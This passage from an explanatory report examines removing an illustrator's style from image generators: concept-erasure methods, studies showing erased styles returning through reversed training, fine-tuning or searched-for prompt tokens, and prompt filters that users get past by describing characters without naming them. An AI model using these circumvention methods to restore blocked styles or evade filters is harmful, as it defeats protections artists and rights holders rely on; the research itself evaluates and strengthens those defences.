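Xiang and colleagues also compared several older methods on Van Gogh, the only style they tested. A style classifier recognised 76% of the unedited model's pictures as Van Gogh's. That share fell to 2% after ESD, 4% after MACE and 42% after SPM, a method based on small adapters. VisualErase reduced it to 0%, and FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. To use VisualErase for the illustrator, though, the developer would need to train on pictures in her style, either her own or imitations from the model.

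### Why a style is harder to erase than a face

A face appears in one part of a picture. A style affects the outlines, colours and textures everywhere in it, so it would make sense if a style also involved more of the network. Zhang and colleagues tested this by checking which layers do the work when an erasure succeeds. They used SPEED to erase 73 artists' styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities, one at a time, and counted an erasure as successful if a recognition program then found the target in fewer than 3% of 100 pictures. For each target, they went on as follows:

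1. They took the original model and replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the same layer from the edited model.
2. They generated pictures and measured how far the target had faded. For styles and objects they used CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a text. For celebrities they used face recognition.
3. They repeated this for each layer, counted any layer that made the target stronger as zero, and divided each layer's effect by the total for all 16.

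The effect of erasing a style was spread across more layers than the effect of erasing a celebrity. On average, the most important layer accounted for 21% of the effect for styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. If every layer mattered equally, each would account for about 6%. The top five layers together accounted for 66% for styles, 70% for objects and 89% for celebrities. Based on how evenly the effect was spread, erasing a style was like relying on about 11 equally important layers, compared with 10 for an object and fewer than four for a celebrity.

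This is good evidence that a small, targeted edit will not remove a style, but weaker evidence that styles are unusual, because the results for objects were nearly the same. Only celebrities differed clearly, and they were also the only group measured with face recognition. A face recogniser can go from a match to no match after one small change, while a CLIP score tends to change gradually, so the measuring tool may explain part of the difference. The artists were also mostly famous, such as Rembrandt, Monet and Warhol. A model has seen far less of a children's illustrator's work and may store her style differently.

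The same researchers then examined which other concepts are affected when one is erased. For each of 50 styles and 50 objects, they chose 24 other concepts: eight closely related to the target, eight moderately related and eight distant. For the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, the close group included "vintage theatrical poster" and the distant group "retro pop poster". They generated pictures of all 24 before and after erasing the target and measured how much the content and style had changed, using the style similarity score (CSD) for style.

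When an object was erased, 46.5% of the eight worst-affected concepts came from the near group and 24.8% from the far group. When a style was erased, the shares were 37.0% and 32.3%, close to the one-third each expected by chance. A second measure of style gave similar results. These figures describe how the damage is distributed, so they do not show that erasing a style does more damage in total.

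The preserve list is harder to write for a style than for an object. A developer erasing dogs can list wolves and foxes and prevent much of the damage to other subjects, but one erasing an illustrator's style would have to list artists whose work looks nothing like hers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should leave the weights unchanged and suppress a style during generation, only when a user requests that style.

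### Hundreds of names on one list

The Mucha and McKernan tests erased one artist at a time, but a working opt-out system would have to erase many. To test how many artists UCE could erase, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They then had the model generate images from COCO's captions of everyday photographs.

| Artists erased | Image quality (FID, lower is better) | Match with the caption (CLIP, higher is better) | Change from the original picture (LPIPS) |
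|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Erasing up to 100 artists' names barely changed image quality. By 500, the model could no longer make decent pictures of ordinary scenes, even though the edits didn't target them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. That is doubtful, because Blank Canvas, the model trained on almost no art, still learned to produce photographs. The edits themselves probably do the harm, because each erased name adds another constraint on the same tables of weights that process words like "dog" and "kitchen".

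This test is from 2023 and covers one method, so newer methods may do better. But they might have to erase hundreds of styles. The same paper cites a catalogue of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can imitate, and if three in ten of those artists opted out, the list would have more than 500 entries.

The good scores at 100 names also don't measure the effect on the people most at risk, the other artists. COCO captions describe things like buses and pizzas and, as Li and colleagues point out, have little to do with the erased concept. A model could pass this test and still have lost much of its ability to work in other artists' styles. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues looked at artists they had neither erased nor preserved, UCE changed those artists' pictures less than three rival methods did, including ESD. UCE also had the smallest effect on the other 24 in the McKernan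 test, though the change was still 0.42.

An artist who never opted out because they had never heard of opt-outs may be glad that the model now imitates them badly. But it is a loss for a painter who prompts the model with their own name to sketch ideas, or who has licensed their style to the company. It also affects users who want a picture in the style of a long-dead artist, whose work anyone may freely imitate.

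Whoever runs the edit chooses the names. In UCE, that person writes both lists and picks the replacement concept. The erase list can follow the opt-outs if the developer can match each one to a name the model has learned to associate with the artist's style. If the illustrator signs her books with a pen name, or if few captions mention her, erasing her legal name will do little to remove her style.

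Opt-out notices identify the artists to erase, but developers have no similar source for the preserve list, because no artist has filed a request for the model to keep imitating them. In the 100-name test, the researchers put 900 artists on the preserve list, and the calculation was designed to keep the model's imitations of all of them intact. A company that did the same to erase the illustrator's style would be protecting its ability to imitate hundreds of other artists, most of whom it had never asked.

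## How erased styles come back

If the company erases the illustrator's style from the March model, the style can still come back in three ways. Someone can deliberately restore it, bring it back by accident while fine-tuning the model for another purpose, or teach the model her style afresh from her pictures, as they could with a model that had never seen her work.

Experiments don't always distinguish incomplete erasure from relearning. If a style returns without any training on pictures of it, the erasure was incomplete, because the model must have kept some ability to draw it. When the style returns after training on the artist's pictures, the model may have learned it again.

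### Avoiding a style or losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still produce the style, but the artist's name no longer guides it there. In destruction-based removal, the name still guides the model towards the style, but the model has become so unlikely to produce such images that it generates something similar instead.

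Someone who types the artist's name can't easily tell which has happened, because either way the picture comes out looking like something else. The researchers therefore tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generating more than 100,000 pictures. Their tests included these:

- Word search: textual inversion, the technique that failed to find a Van Gogh style in Blank Canvas, looks for a new "word" that makes the erased model produce the concept.
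- Extra noise: the system adds some random noise back after each denoising step, so that the picture can wander further from its usual path. The researchers ran this several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept.
- Head start: the original model carries out the first 5 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the picture.

The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues. The middle columns show how often, in percent, a recognition program found the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that had not been erased, so higher is better.

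| Method | Ordinary prompt | Word search | Extra noise | Head start | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
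| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

Every erasure method seems to work when tested with an ordinary prompt. After erasure with UCE, the method best suited to a long list of opt-outs, the word search still found the concept in 71% of pictures. The extra-noise test found it less often, but its results are better evidence that the model had kept the concept, because the test used ordinary prompts and included no picture of the erased concept. The head-start test is weaker evidence because the original model has already begun the picture.

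The methods that came closest to destroying the concept were gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the concept less likely, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that get around the erasure and trains against them. They also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the program recognised in only about 52% of pictures, compared with 75% after UCE. Task Vector, which trains a model towards a concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction, did well in these tests. But when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled the gap with a recognisable piece of the painting.

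Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Ten of the 13 concepts were objects, so the averages mostly reflect results for objects, but nothing in the results suggests that erased styles are harder to recover.

Other researchers had shown in 2024 that specially constructed prompts could get past all seven erasure methods they tested, with no further training. A user can also change the noise from which generation starts. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky (2025) found many starting points from which erased models could still produce an erased concept, so removing it completely may be intractable.

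### Restoring a style on purpose

Anyone with the weights can also train them. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back. One of their techniques needs no pictures by the artist. It reverses ESD's training target, so that the model learns to move towards the style instead of away from it.

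About 200 steps of reversed training were enough to bring the erased styles back. The researchers used CLIP to score how well pictures matched a description such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". Erasure with ESD had lowered the average score for the five artists from 0.219 to 0.093, and the reversed training returned it to 0.217. With UCE, the average fell from 0.211 to 0.100 and then rose to 0.259, above its original level. Reversing the erasure of one object took about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

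They also tried DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that ties a new word to a handful of reference pictures. After 500 steps, the ESD-edited model averaged 0.666, three times the original model's score. For Caravaggio it reached 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Restoring an erased style should return the score to roughly its original level. A score this far above that level suggests that the model learned something new from the training or closely copied the reference pictures, so this part of the experiment can't show how much of the style remained after erasure.

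A test from November 2026 has the same ambiguity. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of six methods. They then added a LoRA adapter to each edited model and trained the adapter for 100 steps on Van Gogh imitations generated by the original model. Each step used one picture, so each adapter was trained on at most 100 pictures.

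Before this training, the researchers' own method, CeFlune, kept Van Gogh's style out of 99% of pictures. That fell to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn held up well, falling from 92% to 72.5%. CeFlune did worst even though it had the lowest average failure rate when the researchers attacked the erased models through prompts, pictures and starting noise. This suggests that a method's resistance to such attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to training.

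AdvUnlearn's erasure may have lasted because it edits the text encoder, while the adapters in this test changed only the image network. If so, someone who swapped in the original encoder would undo much of its advantage. AdvUnlearn also took 53 hours to erase a single object, compared with 1.4 seconds for UCE.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports restoring erased concepts, including artistic styles, to recognisable form on the newer FLUX.1-dev as well, without using a collection of images that show them.

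### Teaching the style afresh

No edit to the original model prevents someone from training it to reproduce the illustrator's style again. With an adapter, even Blank Canvas could learn a style from about two dozen paintings.

To tell whether a model in a restoration experiment recovered a style or learned it anew, researchers would need to train two models on the same pictures, one that had lost the style and one that had never learned it. If the first learned much faster, the difference would measure what the erasure had left behind. Neither Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth test nor the test by Li, Liu and colleagues included this comparison.

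The distinction makes little practical difference to the illustrator once someone has some of her pictures and a copy of the weights. It matters more when people who don't have her pictures fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

### When nobody meant to bring it back

People often fine-tune open-weight models, for instance to draw better hands or imitate a favourite cartoon. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested whether such fine-tuning can undo an erasure. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other styles in sequence, from those most similar to Van Gogh's, such as expressive landscapes and Fauvism, to Cubism and Surrealism.

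For each of the ten, the researchers generated 50 training pictures with a newer model. They used negative prompts and a classifier to keep the erased concept out of them. Then they asked the fine-tuned model for pictures in Van Gogh's style and had another classifier judge the results. It recognised Van Gogh in 98% of the unedited model's pictures. *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives these figures for the edited models:

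| Method | After erasure | After four other styles | After all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| ESD, other layers | 8% | 29% | 44% |
| EDiff | 13% | 54% | 60% |
| SalUn | 15% | 56% | 70% |
| UCE | 31% | 53% | 53% |
| SPM | 73% | 46% | 75% |
| CA | 96% | 93% | 94% |

SPM and CA had barely removed the style, so the last two rows are not evidence that it returned. The style returned most clearly after EDiff and SalUn, where training on just one other style was enough to cross the researchers' threshold for revival. Picasso's style also returned after these two methods, with its recognition rate rising from about 20% to more than 50%.

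Some of this recovery may be new learning too. Fauvist and Impressionist pictures share bright colours and visible brushwork with Van Gogh's, so a model that learns from them may produce pictures that a classifier labels as Van Gogh's, even if it hasn't recovered the erased style. Nine of the 20 test prompts also asked for something "swirling", which suggests his style even if his name has no effect. But the illustrator would have the same problem either way, since a fan who fine-tunes the March model on other people's watercolour animals might make it better at imitating hers.

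Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated the test with four methods. After ESD edited the layers outside cross-attention, Van Gogh's style crossed the threshold at the sixth stage, and recognition peaked at 71%. After ESD edited only the cross-attention layers, recognition never rose above 19%. With UCE, recognition began at 11% and peaked at 24%, so the erasure held, although in the earlier study recognition had started at 31% and reached 53%.

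The two studies differ even more on golf balls, the object both erased. After UCE, the classifier still found golf balls in 1% of pictures in the earlier study and 80% in the later one. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that their settings and the format of the text encoding caused the difference. A company that relies on published figures for UCE without testing its own edited model could be badly wrong about what it has erased.

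Edits to the cross-attention layers survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the word search defeated them easily. These edits break the link between the artist's name and the style, and training on unrelated pictures does little to rebuild that link. The ability to paint in the style remains elsewhere in the network, where a different "word" can still activate it. An edit outside cross-attention weakens that ability more directly, but ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights and can reverse the edit.

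The largest recoveries involved people and objects. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen pictures of the same general kind. After ESD was used to erase 100 celebrities from version 1.4, a recognition program still found the right person in 14% of pictures. After the model was fine-tuned on other celebrities, the program found the right person in 95%. The rate rose from 4% to 39% with MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE.

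Their copyright test used Iron Man, a character like the illustrator's badger, and they did not test artists' styles. Iron Man returned less often, going from 0% to 10% of pictures with ESD and from 0% to 37% with EraseDiff. He did not return with UCE. The researchers could not study larger sets of characters, because erasing more than one character badly damaged the ones they wanted to keep.

Sometimes an erased concept appeared even though the prompt didn't ask for it. After the researchers erased cars and fine-tuned the model on other objects, a request for an aeroplane could produce a car. If characters behave the same way, the badger could appear in a user's picture even if the user never typed his name.

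Suriyakumar and colleagues also used a simplified model to explain why harmless training can have this effect. A training step pushes the weights in certain directions. If some of those directions overlap with the ones that the erasure suppressed, the step will push on the erased concept as well. Their result puts a lower limit on that push:

push on the erased concept ≥ 2 × √(1 − *α*) × √*γ*

Here 1 − *α* is the share of noise in the canvas, and *γ* (gamma) measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If half the canvas is noise and *γ* is 0.04, the limit is 2 × 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.28. Because the formula uses the square root of *γ*, even a small overlap raises the limit noticeably. A second result shows that a weak push can change the weights a lot in directions along which the training pictures vary little.

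In this simplified model, the erased concept therefore always returns to some degree unless the new pictures have nothing in common with it. The model has a single table of weights and no complicated layers, so it can explain the pattern but can't predict how quickly a style would return in a real image generator.

Newer models show a similar weakness, though researchers have done fewer tests on artists' styles there. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell meant to change facts, reduce gender stereotypes or remove unsafe content. Fine-tuning the models on pictures unrelated to the edits, such as 1,220 from the manga series *Naruto*, generally weakened the edits. UCE's edits again lasted better than those of the rival method, ReFACT.

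### Books that a language model can still recite

Text gives clearer evidence of dormant material, because a model cannot reproduce hundreds of consecutive words from a novel by chance. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a company might do to build a writing assistant.

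The fine-tuned models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The researchers had kept these books out of the fine-tuning data and prompted the models only with descriptions of the books' content. Some verbatim passages were longer than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, and fine-tuning on public-domain works had a comparable effect.

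Fine-tuning on synthetic text recovered far less than fine-tuning on real authors' prose, which suggests that the real prose reactivated passages the models had memorised in their original training. The image studies lack a comparison like this. The three models had also memorised the same books in the same places, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one company's system.

The safeguards that failed here were instructions, output filters and training to avoid reciting books, rather than concept erasure. A memorised chapter is also not much like a style, which has no exact passage to compare. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are hosted models, so users can fine-tune them only through a provider's service. An image company that kept the March model on its own servers could open a similar gap in its safeguards by letting customers fine-tune the model.

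### Edits designed to last

Researchers have responded with erasures that are meant to survive further training. Aladawi and colleagues' method, Projected Gradient Unlearning, takes a model that already has an erasure and trains it a little more:

1. The developer chooses concepts that look similar to the erased one. For a golf ball, pearls and eggs worked better than tennis balls and footballs.
2. The system draws these concepts and records which patterns of activity matter most in each layer.
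3. The developer trains the model for 100 more steps. Before each one, an algorithm removes the part of the weight change that lies along those patterns.

Ordinary training would change the model by *g*. This method changes it by *g* − *gP* instead, where *P* is the table that picks out the protected patterns. The process takes about six minutes. In the Van Gogh test, it lowered peak recognition after ESD from 71.4% to 28.6%.

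The researchers describe that result as complete protection, but it fell only just below their 30% threshold for revival. With a stricter or looser protection setting, the style returned at the eighth stage. Golf balls came back at the fourth stage instead of the first. These results contradict the paper's claim that the method guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The algorithm restricts only the developer's own 100 steps, and anyone who downloads the model can train it without that restriction.

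Meta-Unlearning goes further by simulating hostile fine-tuning in advance. It prepares the model so that restoring the erased concept also destroys its ability to draw related, harmless ones. According to Aladawi and colleagues, this preparation takes about two hours on expensive hardware and cannot distinguish an attacker from someone adapting the model for a legitimate purpose. For example, if an illustrator licensed her erased style to a studio, the studio's fine-tuning might destroy the model's ability to draw related styles.

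*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that further training can reverse erasures made by fine-tuning, and proposes a replacement called Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization. Many other methods that their designers call robust are robust to something other than further training. According to *VisualErase*, they build their defences around prompts or encodings associated with the erased concept. These defences may be worthwhile on a hosted model, where users can change the prompt but not the weights. They offer much less protection once the weights are public.

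### Cloaked pictures and deleted adapters

If no edit to the model can stop someone from training an adapter, the illustrator can try to make her pictures harder to learn from. Glaze, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in 2023, cloaks each picture by making small changes to its pixels before she posts it. The badger looks nearly the same to a person, but to an image model the picture resembles work in a quite different style. An adapter trained on enough cloaked pictures should learn the wrong style.

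Cloaking has not held up well in testing. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested whether Glaze and similar tools still work when someone processes the pictures with ordinary software before training on them. The processing removed much of the protection. Human judges found the resulting imitations convincing enough that the researchers concluded none of the tools reliably protects artists. Glaze's makers also say it is not a permanent solution.

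Cloaking would also come late in the illustrator's case, because uncloaked copies of her work are already on her publisher's site and the parent's blog, and anyone can scan a printed book. If someone defeats the current version of Glaze, she can cloak her originals again with a better one, but she can't replace the copies that people have saved. The changes also tend to show most in flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which is a problem for her pale washes. Cloaking therefore makes most sense for new work, to make casual imitation harder.

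Sites where people share adapters can also delete those that imitate the illustrator, whether or not her style has been erased from the underlying model. They can ban whole categories too. In May 2025, CivitAI banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Since copyright generally doesn't protect style, a site's own rules may matter more to her than the law.

First, though, she has to find the adapter, which may have a label like "cosy storybook animals" instead of her name. Deleting it makes it harder for new users to find, but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. The site could block re-uploads of the same file, but if a fan trained a new adapter on the same pictures, it would be a different file, and she would have to find that one too.

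## Blocking and rewriting prompts

If the company kept the March model on its own servers, it can leave the weights alone and check what people ask for. For the illustrator, a prompt filter would work roughly like this:

1. A user asks for a fox on a bicycle in her style and gives her name.
2. The filter compares the words with a list of blocked names, or a language model reads the request and judges whether it breaks the company's policy.
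3. The service refuses the request, rewrites it without her name, or passes it to the image model unchanged.

Checking prompts against a list of names is fast and predictable, but it only catches the spellings on the list. A language model can also catch a nickname or a description, if it has enough information about the artist's work to recognise the reference. It probably does for a famous painter, but for someone who has published a few picture books, the company might have to give the model a description of the work.

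A user whose prompt is refused at least learns that there is a restriction, while rewriting is often hidden. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited the rewriting step in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically can't switch it off, and they can see the rewritten text only through the developer interface.

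Rewriting also does more than remove names. In this audit, it added stereotypes to prompts that mentioned non-Western countries. The researchers confirmed that the rewriting made the pictures more stereotyped by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step.

### Whose names a service blocks

Providers publish little about their lists. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's guidelines describe checks for celebrities in both the prompt and the finished picture. OpenAI's safety document for DALL·E 3 lists five measures, but specifically mentions intellectual property only for prompt rewriting.

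When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it kept DALL·E 3's rule against imitating living artists' styles but said it allowed "broader studio styles". At the time, users were making huge numbers of pictures that looked like stills from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Much of that look comes from Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive, so the rule let users get close to a living artist's style by naming his studio.

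The illustrator works alone, so the rule should cover her. But the filter has to identify her name as a living artist's, and a language model with little about her in its training data may let it through. She would be better protected if she could add her name to the filter herself, as Microsoft has allowed living artists to do. In May 2024, OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let artists opt out of training, but The Decoder reported in October 2025 that it had not launched.

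### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with an app for sharing the results, on 30 September 2025. In the days before, it told studios and talent agencies that copyrighted characters could appear in users' videos unless their owners opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025). However, the app would not show recognisable public figures without their permission.

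Reuters reported in *OpenAI launches new AI video app spun from copyrighted content* that OpenAI officials described the policy as a continuation of how the company treated images, and that Disney had opted out by launch. The trade site Cartoon Brew understood the default to cover visual styles as well as characters.

Opting out was slow because studios and agencies had to make individual requests rather than one blanket request, as TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* explains. That is a nuisance for a studio with a legal department and thousands of characters. The illustrator has only one character to report, her badger, but nobody would have warned her before the launch.

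Users immediately filled the app with SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. In *Sora update #1*, published within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", including the option to block them entirely, and a share of revenue for those who allowed their characters to be used. He compared this to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses and warned that some "edge cases" would still get through.

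The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, was not satisfied, and its chairman, Charles Rivkin, insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rights holders'. By then the original policy had lasted about a week, as Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore* noted.

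Sora 2's new filter blocked some legitimate requests and let through some it was meant to stop. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that it refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, who are in the public domain, and a reporter's request for Dracula in Paris. *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem*, a later 404 Media article, reported that users could still get blocked characters by avoiding their exact names.

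OpenAI then moved towards licensing, and Disney agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use on Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in the company. But on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies began to wind down the deal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports that OpenAI attributed the closure to the need for focus and growing demand for computing power, so the closure is not evidence that the copyright filter failed.

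Sora's website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the developer interface. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. According to Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language summary for DoNews, OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a film-technology start-up, but the terms were unsettled and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights. A new operator would presumably have to build its own filter and find out again who had opted out.

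Rights holders also have to start again with every new service. The Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026, a week after the Chinese company launched its video generator Seedance 2.0. The letter was the association's first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

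### Getting the picture without the name

Researchers had measured the weakness of name filters before Sora 2 came out. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 well-known characters on Playground v2.5, an open-weight image model. The model drew about 60% of the characters recognisably when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt gave a 60-word description without the name.

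Shorter prompts also produced the characters. The researchers counted which words appeared most often alongside each character's name in the captions of a LAION dataset. Five of those words worked almost as well as the long description, and 20 worked better. For some characters, two ordinary words were enough, so a user could easily generate one by accident.

They also simulated DALL·E's rewriting step with GPT-4, using instructions extracted from DALL·E. Rewriting reduced the number of recognisable characters from about 30 to 14. It didn't do better because rewritten prompts could still describe a character's distinctive features. The one for Mario, for example, removed his name but kept his moustache, cap and overalls. Across all the characters, failed rewrites contained more of the telltale caption words than successful ones.

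Adding negative prompts brought the number down to about four, and the pictures still matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse. But the most effective negative prompts contained the character's name, so the system first had to work out which character the user might get. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used the same 50 characters and found that adding instructions to the prompt could also help. These instructions were less effective on larger models when the prompt included the character's name, perhaps because those models had memorised more.

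In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues at Sony sent 1,809 prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and logos to 14 newer image models. The three open-weight models, which they ran on their own computers, refused none. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name, including nearly all of those naming characters or celebrities. Most of the named prompts they let through were for logos. Surrounding the name with a long description did not get prompts past the Amazon and Runway models, although this had worked on an older Stable Diffusion filter.

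When prompts left out the name, services refused only 7–8% of them, averaged over all 14 models, and 27–28% produced something that the researchers' detector recognised. The second figure is rough, because the detector was right only 67.7% of the time in a separate test and tended to report characters and logos that weren't there. Those errors can't explain the gap between 80% and 7–8%, because the detector wasn't used to count refusals. The refusals also include any made after checking the finished picture, since the services don't reveal which filter acted.

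Neither study tested artists' styles. Zhang and colleagues did, on a small scale, when they compared a prompt filter with CAPE, their method for suppressing a style during generation. The filter deletes mentions of an artist's style from the prompt. They tried it on three kinds of request for Van Gogh's style: those that named him, those that described his brushwork and colours, and those that disguised his name with altered spelling, another language or unusual characters. The filter failed on the descriptions and the disguised names, while CAPE weakened the style in all three.

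This comparison has only a few sample pictures for one very famous painter and no scores. A filter that uses a language model might have caught more. Disguising a name can also backfire. He et al. found that even small misspellings of a character's name generally stopped the model from drawing that character, because the model, like the filter, no longer recognised the name.

The illustrator's relative obscurity may help her here. In Hoag and colleagues' test, services refused better-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as lesser-known ones, but the better-known subjects appeared in images 1.7 times as often. "Swirling brushstrokes" leads a model to Van Gogh's style because so many captions connect the two, whereas a request for loose ink and pale greens could match the work of many illustrators.

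### Requests that should have gone through

A name filter treats every use of an artist's name the same way, whatever the user's purpose. A lecturer might want a picture that contrasts an illustrator's outlines with Beatrix Potter's, and a cartoonist might want to make fun of the illustrator's badger. A language model that screens prompts could allow such uses, but users could then lie about their purpose.

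Names are also ambiguous. If the illustrator were called Heather Field, a filter that ignored capital letters would refuse a request for a heather field at dusk. She might also share her name with a living painter who is happy to be imitated, and a list that contains only names would block them both. *InGuard* (2026), a project on safety filters for image models, tests for this kind of overblocking. Its five blocked characters include Elsa, whose name is a common first name, and Snow White, who appeared in a folk tale long before the Disney film. The test counts it as a mistake if the filter stops an unlisted character, a companion from the same series or a lookalike.

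The lookalike rule makes sense for users but conflicts with what rights holders want. He et al. showed that a prompt can produce a character without naming it, so a filter that allows every description will miss some of these prompts. A filter that also blocks descriptions will stop people who wanted a different animal in a raincoat.

It may not be clear who could ask for a block on a style. Hundreds of people contribute to a studio's style over decades, and some leave and keep drawing that way. A tradition such as mid-century picture-book illustration has no owner.

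Wrongful refusals seem to be rare for ordinary requests. *WeGenBench* (2026) sent 2,000 general prompts to each of three commercial image systems. GPT-Image-2 failed to produce a picture for 39 of them, Google's Nano Banana 2 for 36 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 for seven. The researchers attribute these failures to safety filters and copyright restrictions. The failure rate was below 2% for all three systems, but it would be higher for people who work with existing characters and styles, such as teachers and critics.

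### The case for blocking names anyway

Defenders of prompt filters reply that most users simply type the artist's name. He et al. and Hoag et al. wrote their own prompts, so their results can't confirm how common this is. The claim is plausible, though, because someone who wants the illustrator's style and knows her name has little reason to try describing her outlines first.

Name filters can also cover gaps left by training-data exclusion. Besides Mickey Mouse, the openly licensed CommonCanvas draws Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man when a prompt names them, according to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026). A filter could block those requests as soon as someone adds the names to its list.

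A name filter may work better for the illustrator than for Mario, because few other short phrases lead to her work. If she licensed her style later, the company could take her name off the list. The filter would not prevent accidental copies of her badger. It would also miss a user who uploads her bridge cover and asks for "more like this", unless the company also checks uploaded pictures.

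## Steering generation away from a style

Steering acts while the model is generating the image, unlike a prompt filter, which acts beforehand. If a user asks for a fox on a bicycle in the illustrator's style, a steered model should still produce the fox and the bicycle, but with outlines and colours that don't resemble the illustrator's.

### Negative guidance

Writing "not in the style of Van Gogh" in a prompt is unreliable, because models that connect pictures with text struggle with negation, as *VSF* (2025) notes. Users of image generators turned instead to negative prompts, which replace the prediction without a prompt in the guidance formula:

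guided prediction = *N* + *s* × (*P* − *N*)

*P* is the noise prediction for the user's prompt, *N* is the prediction for the unwanted style, and *s* is the guidance weight. As in ordinary guidance, a weight of 1 gives *P*. Higher weights push each step past *P*, away from *N*. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, *P* + *φ* × (*P* − *N*), where *φ* = *s* − 1 is the strength of the extra push.

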